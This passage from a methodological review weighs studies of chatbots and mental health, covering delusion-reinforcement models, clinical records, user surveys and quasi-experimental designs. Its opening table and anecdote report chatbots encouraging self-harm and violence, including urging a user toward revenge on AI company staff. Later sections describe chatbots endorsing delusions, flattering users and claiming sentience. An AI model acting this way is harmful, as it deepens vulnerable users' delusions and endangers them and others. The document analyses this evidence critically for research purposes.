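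| Chatbot's response | To suicidal thoughts | To violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. This reply is dangerous regardless of what he would have done without it.

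The percentages are much less certain than the example. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand, but relied on the language model to label the chatbot's responses. When they checked a sample of those labels, they confirmed only three of ten messages flagged as facilitating self-harm and three of ten flagged as facilitating violence. If the same rate held here, the 7 or so cases of encouraging self-harm would fall to about 2, and the 27 or so cases of encouraging violence to about 8. This correction may be too large, because a flag is more likely to be right when the user has just mentioned violence. Only three users wrote more than four suicidal messages, and two wrote more than four violent ones, so the table describes a few people's conversations and is a poor guide to how chatbots usually respond.

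### Four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to estimate how users and chatbots influenced each other. The researchers labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. Users endorsed one in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6%. The researchers then built a statistical model with four paths.

| Path | From | To | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
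|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Chatbot | User | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Entrenchment | User | User | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Mirroring | User | Chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Self-consistency | Chatbot | Chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Strength and average influence are in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For a user's message, the model is

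log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + 1.25 × R + 1.01 × E

R is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier endorsements, and E is that of the user's own. Statisticians call such quantities latent states, because they infer them from the messages without observing them. Both fade with each message the user sends. For reinforcement,

new R = e^(−0.86) × (old R + number of delusional chatbot messages since the user's last one)

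The influence falls to about 42% of its previous level with each turn (e^(−0.86) ≈ 0.42), so its half-life is 0.81 turns. The chatbot's messages follow an equation of the same form.

### One delusional message, followed through

In the model, one delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the average user's next message endorses a delusion from 4.8% to about 8%. The user's baseline is −2.98 in log-odds, and the chatbot's message adds 1.25, which decays to 0.42 × 1.25 = 0.53 before the user's next message. Adding the full 1.25 to the baseline would give about 15%, which overstates the effect because it ignores the decay.

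| User's message | Remaining influence | Chance of endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot's delusional message | 0 | 4.8% |
| First one after it | 0.53 | 7.9% |
| Second | 0.22 | 6.0% |
| Third | 0.09 | 5.3% |

The effect is small and soon disappears if neither the user nor the chatbot endorses another delusion. A single endorsement by the user has a larger effect on the chatbot, raising the chance that its next message endorses a delusion from about 7% to 21%.

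If the chatbot endorses a delusion before every message the user sends, R levels off at about 0.73, and a user who has not endorsed a delusion has an 11% chance of doing so. If the user has also been endorsing delusions in every message, the chance is 72%, compared with 51% if the chatbot endorses none. In this model, the same chatbot messages therefore add about 6 percentage points for the first user and 21 for the second.

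The largest average influence was the chatbot's influence on itself. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's earlier endorsements of delusions had raised the odds of another endorsement to more than seven times the baseline. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

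The model also assumes that all influence disappears when a new conversation begins. This is doubtful for a chatbot with a memory and even more doubtful for a person, since opening a new chat doesn't end someone's belief in a conspiracy.

### Removing the chatbot's influence from the model

To test whether reinforcement mattered, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second version of the model without it. In this version, users could influence chatbots, but chatbots could not influence users. The researchers compared the versions by their log-likelihood, which measures how probable each version makes the labels in the logs. It was −128,698.67 for the full model and −130,192.91 for the reduced one. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference:

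2 × (130,192.91 − 128,698.67) ≈ 2,988

The test has three degrees of freedom because removing the path removes three parameters from the model: the path's average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its rate of decay. If the reduced model were correct, the test statistic would exceed 7.8 only about 5% of the time, so chance does not plausibly explain the observed value of 2,988.

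But a statistic can be very large because there are many messages, even if the improvement for each one is slight. The difference in log-likelihood is about 1,494 across 180,921 user messages, or 0.008 per message. On average, the full model gives each observed label a probability about 0.8% higher in relative terms, for example 50.4% instead of 50%. The chatbot's messages certainly help to predict the user's, but only slightly for a typical message.

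### Why prediction is not a counterfactual

This kind of evidence is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if the past of both series predicts the second better than the second's past alone. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, warns that the name can mislead, because the method tests for prediction, not causation. For example, breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure. If researchers don't measure breathing, heart rate may appear to drive blood pressure even when it doesn't.

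Mania could play the same role in a chat log. In an invented example, a user is manic in half of all weeks. In manic weeks, 40% of the user's messages and 40% of the chatbot's endorse a delusion, compared with 5% of each in calm weeks, and neither side's endorsements affect the other's. After a user message that endorses no delusion, the chance that the user's next message endorses one is 34% if the chatbot's last message endorsed one and 15% if it didn't. The chatbot's message improves the prediction only because it helps indicate whether the user is manic. Using a longer record of the user's own messages would reduce this difference, but might not eliminate it.

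A chatbot can detect mania only through what the user writes, but this model includes only whether each message endorsed a delusion, so it misses other signs of mania that the chatbot could respond to. A manic user might send ten pages of excited questions at four in the morning without endorsing anything, and the chatbot might then be the first to state the delusion. The user's next message would agree with it, and the model would attribute the delusion to the chatbot even though the user was about to express it anyway.

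Lost sleep is harder to interpret. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such episodes, and the disruptions these people described included sleep deprivation. It is a confounder if it came first, but if the conversations kept people awake, it was one of the ways the chatbot harmed them.

Errors in the labels can also create a false link. Human raters who judged a sample of user messages confirmed only 67% of those that the language model had labelled as endorsing a delusion. Because the labels record the user's state imperfectly, the chatbot's messages can improve predictions just by supplying information the labels missed. The language model also saw the preceding messages when it labelled each one, so if a user wrote "yes, exactly" after a delusional reply, the label could depend on what the chatbot had written.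 That may be the right way to read the message, but it builds a connection between the chatbot's messages and the user's labels into the data.

Even perfect labels would describe only the messages, not the person's illness. The reduced model is just a worse description of the same conversations, all of which included the chatbot, so it doesn't show what would have happened without one. An experiment could get closer to showing that, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to provoke delusional episodes.

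### More than an echo

Removing reinforcement from the model made its fit much worse. This counts against the view that a chatbot merely repeats the user's delusions without affecting what the user writes next, because in that case the removal should have made almost no difference. The chatbots in these logs also endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users did, and the chatbots' earlier endorsements influenced their later ones more than the users' endorsements did.

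Mania and labelling errors could account for some of the lost predictive power, so the result doesn't disprove the echo view. But anyone who holds that view now has to explain why the chatbot's messages predict the user's so consistently. The result also leaves open a different sceptical view, that the chatbot influenced what people wrote from one message to the next, but their illness ran much the same course over the following months as it would have without the chatbot.

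### What 185 reports add

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, September 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that people submitted through a form on the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-five were first-hand, and 90 came from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience found delusions in 102 accounts (55.1%), 50 of which described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide, and eight accounts described a recovery.

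The accounts describe these people's lives in more detail than the chat logs do. More than half mention social isolation, a third mention the breakdown of a relationship, 16.8% mention a lost job, and 15.7% mention loss of sleep. But nobody interviewed these people or checked their medical records, so they may have had problems that the accounts don't mention. For the same reason, the eight recoveries can't be used to calculate a recovery rate.

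Second-hand accounts mentioned isolation more often than first-hand ones by 54 percentage points, and loss of insight by 38 points. People may not notice either while they are delusional, and relatives may be more likely to report severe cases. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appears in 54.7% of first-hand accounts and 8.9% of second-hand ones, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. The overall figure of 32.4% is therefore probably too low, and it does not support the claim that chatbots mostly harm people with no psychiatric history.

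For 29% of the accounts, the raters initially disagreed about whether delusions were present, and a third rater settled the disagreements. Morrin and colleagues rightly treat their findings as preliminary signals, not as evidence of how common the harm is or what caused it. Like doctors' reports of suspected drug side effects, the findings can suggest what a proper study should look for.

The accounts also do not independently confirm the Stanford findings. The Human Line Project supplied the accounts and some of the chat logs, so the same people may appear in both.

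### The missing comparison logs

Choosing people because they came to harm, which is called selection on the outcome, makes it impossible to tell which features of their conversations were dangerous. The chatbot claimed or implied sentience in 18 of the 19 logs, or 95%. Without logs from similar people who stayed well, we can't tell whether such claims help predict who becomes delusional. They would be a strong warning sign if they appeared in only 10% of those logs, but no help if they appeared in 95%.

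Selection can also inflate the estimates of influence. People are more likely to contact a support group about chatbots if their delusions visibly grew along with the conversations. Someone who didn't take it seriously when a chatbot endorsed a strange idea has no reason to contact the group. An average strength of 1.25 among people who were harmed could therefore be much higher than the average among all users.

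The closest thing to a comparison group comes from *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 187,093 conversations from 766 ordinary ChatGPT users, who each filled in a depression questionnaire. The 195 users with at least moderate symptoms had more conversations about mental health and a larger share of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2%, compared with 9.7%). But ChatGPT's overall sycophancy score was almost the same for both groups (3.86 and 3.83). If the researchers had collected logs only from depressed users, they could easily have blamed sycophancy for the depression.

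Sehgal and colleagues measured symptoms only once and did not ask about delusions, so their data can't replace the missing logs. Their sample of 766 people is also far too small, since at OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, we would expect it to include fewer than one such person. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from old Reddit posts because they had no real chatbot conversations from the people who wrote the posts.

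Researchers especially need logs from people who resembled the 19 before their delusions began, in their hours of use, sleep, psychiatric history and choice of chatbot, but who did not deteriorate. They also need logs from people whom a chatbot talked down. Mehta and colleagues modelled only endorsements, so a chatbot that gently questioned a delusion counted the same as one that changed the subject. Their model can't show whether such replies contained or relieved anyone's distress. A support group is unlikely to find people who were talked down, since someone who dropped a frightening idea after ten minutes may never learn that they were in danger.

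Moore and colleagues urge AI companies to share anonymised chat data with independent researchers, including worrying cases that did not end in reported harm. Researchers could then select everyone who had begun to voice a delusional belief, whatever happened next, and compare the replies they received. Sicker users might still get worse replies, but chatbots' replies also vary by chance. By running the same chatbot many times on the conversation up to the point where the user voiced the belief, researchers could estimate how often it would have endorsed that belief. Among users whose chatbots were equally likely to do so, chance would decide which users had their beliefs endorsed. If those users consented to having their health followed, researchers could compare how those whose beliefs were endorsed and the rest fared over the next few months.

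## Reading health records and user surveys

Chat logs preserve every message but reveal little about the user's health. Health records cover the diagnoses and treatment of hundreds of thousands of people, but a chatbot appears in them only if the patient mentioned it and a clinician wrote it down. Surveys can reach people who never see a clinician, but only those willing to answer. In all of these studies, how people came to be included can influence the results as much as any effect the chatbot had on them.

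### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (2025), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the psychiatric notes of one Danish region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both. The region treated nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025, and staff wrote more than ten million notes about them, according to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026). Only 181 notes, on 126 patients, contained a search term. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of the patients.

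| What the notes described | Patients |
|---|---|
| Worsened delusions | 11 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| A worsened eating disorder | 5 |
| Other possible harms, including mania and compulsive use | 16 |
| Seemingly constructive use, such as learning about symptoms or easing loneliness | 32 |
| Help with practical tasks | 20 |

The notes can't show whether any of the 38 patients would have been better off without the chatbot. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His caution is reasonable because chatbots readily agree with delusions, but 38 cases without a comparison group add little evidence for it.

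The count is almost certainly too low. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and only 126 patients, or 0.23% of those treated, had notes that mentioned them. Surveys cited by Diel and colleagues suggest that between a quarter and a half of people use chatbots for their mental health. Even if only 5% of the Danish patients had ever used a chatbot, fewer than one in twenty of those users would have had it recorded in their notes.

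Ascertainment bias, which arises when researchers are more likely to find some cases than others, can distort the apparent balance between harm and benefit in health records. Suppose that chatbots harm 100 patients and help 1,000. If clinicians write down 30% of the harms, because harmed patients need treatment, and 2% of the benefits, the notes will include 30 patients who were harmed and 20 who were helped. Readers would conclude that harm was more common, even though ten times as many patients benefited.

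Ascertainment bias can also create a trend. Aarhus University reports a clear rise over time in notes about potentially harmful use, and Østergaard attributes part of it to greater awareness among staff. The number of recorded cases equals the number of harmed patients multiplied by the share whose clinicians learn of the harm and write it down. If 200 patients are harmed every year while that share grows from 2% to 10%, recorded cases will rise from 4 to 20.

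Clinicians now have tools for asking patients about chatbot use, such as *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*. If clinicians adopt these tools, recorded cases will probably rise again. That would be good for patients, but researchers would need to report how many patients clinicians asked as well as how many cases they found.

### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched their own records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The increase was a good reason to investigate, but it also makes it doubtful that Vanderbilt's results apply to other hospitals. Staff at hospitals that had seen no such patients would have had less reason to search, and perhaps less reason to mention chatbots in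 their notes.

The results appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, started with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched the notes for AI-related words and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. This left 73 people:

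- 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, in the raters' judgment
- 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use
- 17 who had used AI neutrally, for example to look up recipes

The researchers then sorted the 28 patients with "AI psychosis" by the chatbot's role, using categories from a typology by Flathers and colleagues.

| Category | What the chatbot does | Patients |
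|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in someone who was healthy | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Labeling a chatbot a catalyst implies that the patient would have stayed well without it, at least for a time, and labeling it an amplifier implies that the patient would have been less ill. A chatbot could become the object of a delusion without making the illness worse. The raters agreed on 83.3% of these labels, but they had no way to check them against what would have happened without the chatbot.

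The absence of coauthors is weak evidence that chatbots rarely coauthor delusions, because a rater can't recognise a coauthor without knowing what the chatbot wrote. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients tell clinicians that they use chatbots but not what the conversations contained. A clinician who hears only "ChatGPT agreed with me" will describe an amplifier. *Characterizing the spiral*, by contrast, proposes that chatbots help to build delusions over time, and the logs of the 19 harmed users contained many delusional messages from chatbots.

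The small number of catalysts is more informative. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. These records therefore give little support to the idea that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic.

### Why first episodes might stand out

Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users (18%). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible because a belief still forming may be easier to reinforce. Age probably doesn't explain the difference, since the median ages were 27.5 and 29.

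Differences in what clinicians write down could explain it, though. Clinicians look for a trigger when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, and weeks of conversation with a chatbot are an obvious candidate. They have less reason to look for one when someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years relapses. They also know more about the daily lives of long-term patients, so they are more likely to record neutral chatbot use in those patients' notes.

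Suppose 1,000 first-episode patients and 3,000 long-term patients use chatbots, which worsen psychosis in 2% of each group. Clinicians record half of the worsened cases among first-episode patients but only a tenth among long-term patients. Among the remaining patients, they record neutral chatbot use for 0.3% of the first-episode group and 0.5% of the long-term group.

| | First episode | Long-term illness | First-episode share |
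|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 1,000 | 3,000 | 25% |
| Worsened by a chatbot | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Worsened, and in the notes | 10 | 6 | 63% |
| Neutral use, and in the notes | 3 | 15 | 17% |

The last two percentages are close to the 61% and 18% at Vanderbilt, although both groups in the example are equally vulnerable. Nobody knows the real recording rates, so the example doesn't show that Bergson and colleagues are wrong. To test their suggestion, clinicians would have to ask every patient with psychosis the same questions about chatbots, whether or not it was their first episode.

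The timing is similarly hard to interpret. Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was known for sycophancy, which might explain this, but so might growth in chatbot use and in clinicians' awareness of the problem. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the cases.

### Why 0.013% cannot be compared with 0.07%

Twenty-eight patients are 0.013% of 215,712. Bergson and colleagues write that this figure "converges with" OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two percentages measure different things.

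| | Vanderbilt | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a case | A diagnosed patient whose notes describe chatbot use that worsened psychosis | A user whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Out of whom | Everyone who received mental health care, including people who never used a chatbot | Everyone who used ChatGPT that week |
| Over what period | More than three years | One week |
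| Does a case imply that the chatbot did harm? | Yes, in the raters' judgment | No |

The Vanderbilt figure depends heavily on the period and the denominator. The records cover about 176 weeks. If each case lasted ten weeks, between one and two would have been active in an average week, or about 0.0007% of all the patients. That is roughly a hundredth of OpenAI's share, though the true weekly figure would be higher because not all the patients were in care at the same time. Narrowing the denominator also raises the rate. Only people with a psychotic disorder could count as cases, and if one in twenty patients had one, the rate among them over the whole period would be 0.26%.

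The Danish study's figure happens to match OpenAI's even more closely. Its 38 patients are 0.07% of nearly 54,000, the same percentage, but the count includes people with eating disorders and covers almost three years.

Health records can't establish either claim in the headline of Dolan (2026), *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. The count would be low if harm were rare, but also if it were common and clinicians seldom recorded it. The patients were certainly ill, but the records can't show that a chatbot made them worse.

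### Character.AI users a year later

Surveying the same people more than once can show what changed. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with characters such as fictional heroes, romantic partners or therapists. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. Those who were still heavily engaged with chatbots reported lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person.

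The paper's subtitle describes this as sustained companionship predicting lower well-being, which suggests that the chatbot use came first. But once the researchers accounted for well-being at the first survey and chatbot use at the second, use at the first survey had no significant direct association with later well-being. The remaining association was indirect. The researchers calculated it by multiplying the tendency of heavy users to remain heavy users by the link between heavy use and low well-being at the second survey. Only the first of these has a clear order in time, because the researchers measured later use and later well-being together.

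Reverse causation is the most likely bias. People who felt worse during the year may have chatted more as a result, which would make Character.AI look more harmful than it is. The same problem affects the time people spent with others, because the researchers measured it only at the second survey. The indirect association through time spent with others is also tiny. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intensive at the start went with well-being that was 0.03 standard deviations lower.

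Missing answers may have pushed the result in the same direction. Heavy users and people with high well-being were both less likely to return for the second survey, so heavy users who felt well were the most likely to be missing. Their absence would make heavy use look worse among those who remained. Zhang and colleagues corrected for differences they had measured at the first survey, but they couldn't know how the missing 63% had been doing since then.

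### Depression scores and ChatGPT histories

The 187,093 ChatGPT conversations that Sehgal and colleagues collected are a much more exact record of use than people's memories. But each participant has only one depression score, which covers the two weeks before the survey, so nobody knows how depressed they were when the conversations began.

Mental health came up in 5.7% of conversations among people with at least moderate symptoms and 3.1% among the others. Reverse causation is again the most likely bias, because depressed people have more reason to discuss their mental health, which could make such conversations look like a cause of depression. The comparison could equally hide benefits. If ChatGPT had helped someone recover from depression last year, that person would now be in the low-symptom group, with a long history of conversations about despair.

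ChatGPT also seemed to agree more uncritically with the depressed users, but the difference did not remain after the researchers adjusted for topic, model, date and users' characteristics. Topic was a confounder because depressed users more often had the kinds of conversation in which ChatGPT is agreeable with anyone.

It is hard to tell how someone is doing, even from their complete chat history. Sehgal and colleagues trained models to flag users as depressed based on the language of their conversations. Of the users the best model flagged, 34% had at least moderate symptoms, compared with the 25% expected from flagging users at random.

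The sample probably also leaves out some people in crisis. Participants had to share their conversations, and someone who had written about a suicide plan or a secret mission might well refuse. The chat histories collected would then show fewer signs of crisis than those of ChatGPT users in general.

### Improvement among people who kept using Ash

Studies that report benefits deserve the same scrutiny. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement*, a 2026 study by Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, followed 1,284 new users of the mental health chatbot Ash for four weeks, without a comparison group. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10. Sleep and satisfaction with relationships also improved, and users left home slightly more often.

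Regression to the mean could explain much of this, because people tend to download a mental health app when they feel worse than usual. Initial life satisfaction scores accounted for 28.1% of the variation in later ones, a correlation of about 0.53. We can put that correlation into the formula for regression to the mean and try different values for the users' normal average.

| Users' normal average | Expected score after four weeks, with no effect from Ash | Share of the 0.50-point rise explained |
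|---|---|---|
| 4.96 | 4.96 | None |
| 5.5 | 5.21 | About half |
| 6.0 | 5.45 | Nearly all |

The researchers cite an average satisfaction of 6.7 across many countries. Ash's users may normally be less satisfied than that, but returning to a usual average of about 6 could explain their whole improvement without Ash.

The study also included only people who answered the week-four questionnaire. They had used Ash on a median of 19 days out of 28, more than typical users. Anyone who found Ash useless or upsetting and deleted it in the first week was excluded, which probably biases the results in its favour. Some people may also have left because they felt better, which would bias the results against Ash. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, as well as regression to the mean and natural recovery.

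People who used Ash on more days improved slightly more, but those who were already improving may have been more willing to keep using it, as in the trials of Kai and the hospital app. The number of active days accounted for only about 1% of the remaining variation in life satisfaction.

The researchers also checked for a possible harm by asking users to rate the statement "I have special abilities that others do not" from 1 to 4. The average rating hardly changed, from 2.19 to 2.18. This is some evidence against a general drift towards grandiosity, but much weaker evidence against mania in a few people, who would barely change the average and may have been less likely to fill in a questionnaire.

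Two of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the other two received money from it. These ties are a reason to want an independent trial, but the lack of a comparison group would be just as serious a problem without them.

### Thirty Replika users who said it kept them alive

The best-known claim that a chatbot prevents suicide comes from Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. In late 2021 they surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika, a companion app, for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". The abstract describes this result as halting suicidal ideation, which is a different outcome from preventing an attempt.

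These statements deserve to be taken seriously because people know things about their own crises that researchers can't observe, and no question about suicide had led them to this answer. But each statement is a belief about what would have happened without Replika. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, so some of the 30 would probably have survived anyway.

The researchers don't report how many participants had been suicidal, so the 3% isn't a success rate. If 60 had been, Replika helped half of them, by their own account; if 300 had been, it helped a tenth. Others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it.

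The people missing from the survey are a bigger problem, because their absence favours Replika. The survey could not include anyone who had died, and it excluded people who had stopped using Replika within a month. The choice of outcomes also favours Replika, since all four were benefits, from companionship to preventing suicide. The researchers mention a few complaints, including one from a participant who felt dependent on Replika, but they did not count how many people it had made worse.

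In November 2025, npj Mental Health Research published a criticism of Maples et al.'s paper by Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz. They objected that the paper left out how Replika had been marketed and used, according to SOCKS's *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*, a University of Vermont notice. The Luddite's *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), a blog post from the critics' side, explains that the omission matters because many people chose Replika for romantic or sexual companionship, so its users may differ from those of other chatbots.

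Maples and colleagues replied that marketing, especially from after their survey, is not evidence of who took part, and that 50% of participants were men and 37% women. This doesn't answer the objection, because both the men and the women could have wanted an AI partner. The critics also pointed out that Maples runs a company that sells AI tutoring to students. Maples and colleagues denied any financial connection to the research but declared the company in their reply.

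The criticism limits how far the result applies to other chatbots, but it doesn't show that the 30 students were mistaken. The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. Without one, the study gives no basis for Maples's later claim in an interview, quoted by The Luddite, that the research "actually has proven" that AI companions can halt suicidal ideation.

Replika also changed after the survey. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* reports that the company cut off romantic role play in 2023, which many users said pushed them into crises. The article also mentions screenshots in which Replika encouraged suicide. These reports show that Replika can endanger users, just as the 30 accounts show that it can save lives, but neither source shows how often this happens.

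*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Comparing this figure with the 3% in the Replika survey doesn't show whether chatbots do more harm than good, because the adolescents reported what a chatbot had written, while the students reported what they believed Replika had prevented. Neither survey measured whether respondents would have been better or worse off without a chatbot.

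### Questions to ask of any such study

- Who could enter it? If people had to keep using the chatbot to qualify, it will probably look better than it is. If they had to be in psychiatric care, it will probably look worse, because anyone it kept well enough to stay out of care is missing.
- Whom did the researchers or clinicians ask? They can estimate how common something is only if they ask everyone the same question, and not just the people who seem likely to say yes.
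- What came first? The study needs a measure of health from before the chatbot use began. Two surveys are not enough if the use and the outcome both come from the second one.
- Who is the comparison group? It should consist of people who were about equally ill at the start, and researchers should look for good and bad outcomes among them just as hard.

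## Using changes over time to approximate an experiment

Most people's chatbot use rises and falls from week to week. Sometimes a company or government changes it by withdrawing a model, adding a safeguard or blocking a service. Researchers can use these changes to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but each study design relies on an assumption in place of random assignment.

| Design | What researchers compare | Main assumption | Data needed |
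|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated trial | Chatbot users and similar people who don't use one | Researchers have measured everything that affects both use and the outcome | Health and circumstances at the start, then follow-up of both groups |
| Self-controlled study | One person's heavy-use weeks and their other weeks | No other cause of relapse changes along with use, and relapse doesn't drive use | Dates of use and of relapses for the same people |
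| Interrupted time series | A trend before and after a change | The old trend would have continued | Many weeks or months of counts, mostly from before the change |
| Difference-in-differences | The change in an affected group and in an unaffected one | Both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount | The outcome in both groups, before and after |

### Writing down the trial nobody ran

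In an emulated trial, researchers write a protocol for the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as they can with existing data. The protocol sets out who could join, what each group would do, when follow-up would start and how to measure the outcome. Researchers then adjust for measured differences between the groups, for example by giving more weight to non-users who resemble users.

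Researchers can easily choose the wrong date to start follow-up. Suppose they define users as people who kept using a chatbot for three months, but count suicides from the first day of use. Anyone who died during those three months could not qualify as a user, so users would have no deaths in that period even if the chatbot were dangerous. To avoid this, researchers have to classify people by what they had done by the time follow-up began.

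*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used three waves of a survey of American adults, from June 2024 to January 2025, to compare people who used generative AI at least several times a week with people who used it less. At follow-up, the frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire (confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). The same team's earlier survey, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but it measured use and depression at the same time. The two results are consistent if depression, or something that causes it, leads people to use AI more.

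If the adjustment worked, frequent use didn't raise the average score by more than about 0.6 points. That is reassuring about ordinary use but is weak evidence about crises, because a few people could be seriously harmed without changing the average much. Perlis and colleagues also looked for groups in which AI had a different effect and found none. But only 3,109 of the original 19,099 participants answered the follow-up, and probably fewer than 500 of those were frequent users. The survey also covered AI use for work and school, and anyone who had got worse and quit using AI before the first wave would have counted as an infrequent user.

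Nobody appears to have published an emulated trial of chatbot use and psychiatric crises, but one could include everyone discharged from a psychiatric hospital. Researchers would compare patients who began using a companion chatbot in their first week at home with similar patients who didn't, and follow both groups for relapse and self-harm.

### Comparing a person's heavy-use weeks with their other weeks

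Even carefully matched users and non-users may differ in ways nobody measured. A self-controlled case series avoids this problem by comparing people with themselves. Researchers include only people who had the outcome, and check whether it happened more often in their heavy-use weeks than in their other weeks. Genes, childhood and long-standing illness can't distort the result because they are the same in both sets of weeks, but lost sleep, drug use and missed medication still can.

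In an invented example, 200 people each relapse once in a year that contains 8 heavy-use weeks. Sixty relapses fall in those weeks and 140 in the other 44:

rate ratio = (60 ÷ 8) ÷ (140 ÷ 44) = 7.5 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 2.4

Relapses appear to be more than twice as common during heavy use. But health records usually give the date of an admission or doctor's visit, which may be weeks after the illness began. If 25 of the 60 people had begun to relapse before their heavy use started, and restlessness and poor sleep then kept them chatting, those 25 relapses should be counted in the weeks without heavy use.

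| | Relapses in 8 heavy-use weeks | Relapses in 44 other weeks | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated by admission | 60 | 140 | 2.4 | 1.7 to 3.2 |
| Dated by first symptoms | 35 | 165 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.7 |

The corrected result is compatible with no effect at all, although researchers changed the dates of only one relapse in eight.

Errors can also make the chatbot look safer than it is. If weeks of heavy use cause a relapse two weeks after the person cuts back, the relapse counts against the lighter weeks. Researchers can extend the risk period by a few weeks, but they should choose its length before seeing the results. Relapse can also change later use, for example if a hospital takes away the patient's phone.

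That last problem is unavoidable when the outcome is death, since nobody uses a chatbot afterwards. A case-crossover study uses only data from before the event. Researchers might compare the day before a suicide attempt with the same weekday a week earlier. People whose use was the same on both days don't affect the result. If 30 people chatted heavily only on the day before the attempt and 12 only on the earlier day, the odds ratio is 30 ÷ 12, or 2.5. Because the comparison day always comes first, a general rise in chatbot use would raise the ratio. Researchers can correct for this by making the same comparison in people who didn't attempt suicide, but it's harder to correct for a crisis that built up overnight and led the person to use the chatbot.

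No published study appears to have used either self-controlled design to test whether chatbots affect psychosis or suicide. Both designs need exact dates of use, which patients rarely remember.

### Replika users on Reddit

Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in a comparison group, which can start from a different level. Suppose that companion-app users' average depression score rises from 12 to 15 in the year after they sign up, while the average for similar people who don't sign up rises from 11 to 12. The estimated effect of the app is (15 − 12) − (12 − 11), or a 2-point increase in depression score. This estimate relies on parallel trends, the assumption that the users' average would also have risen by 1 point without the app.

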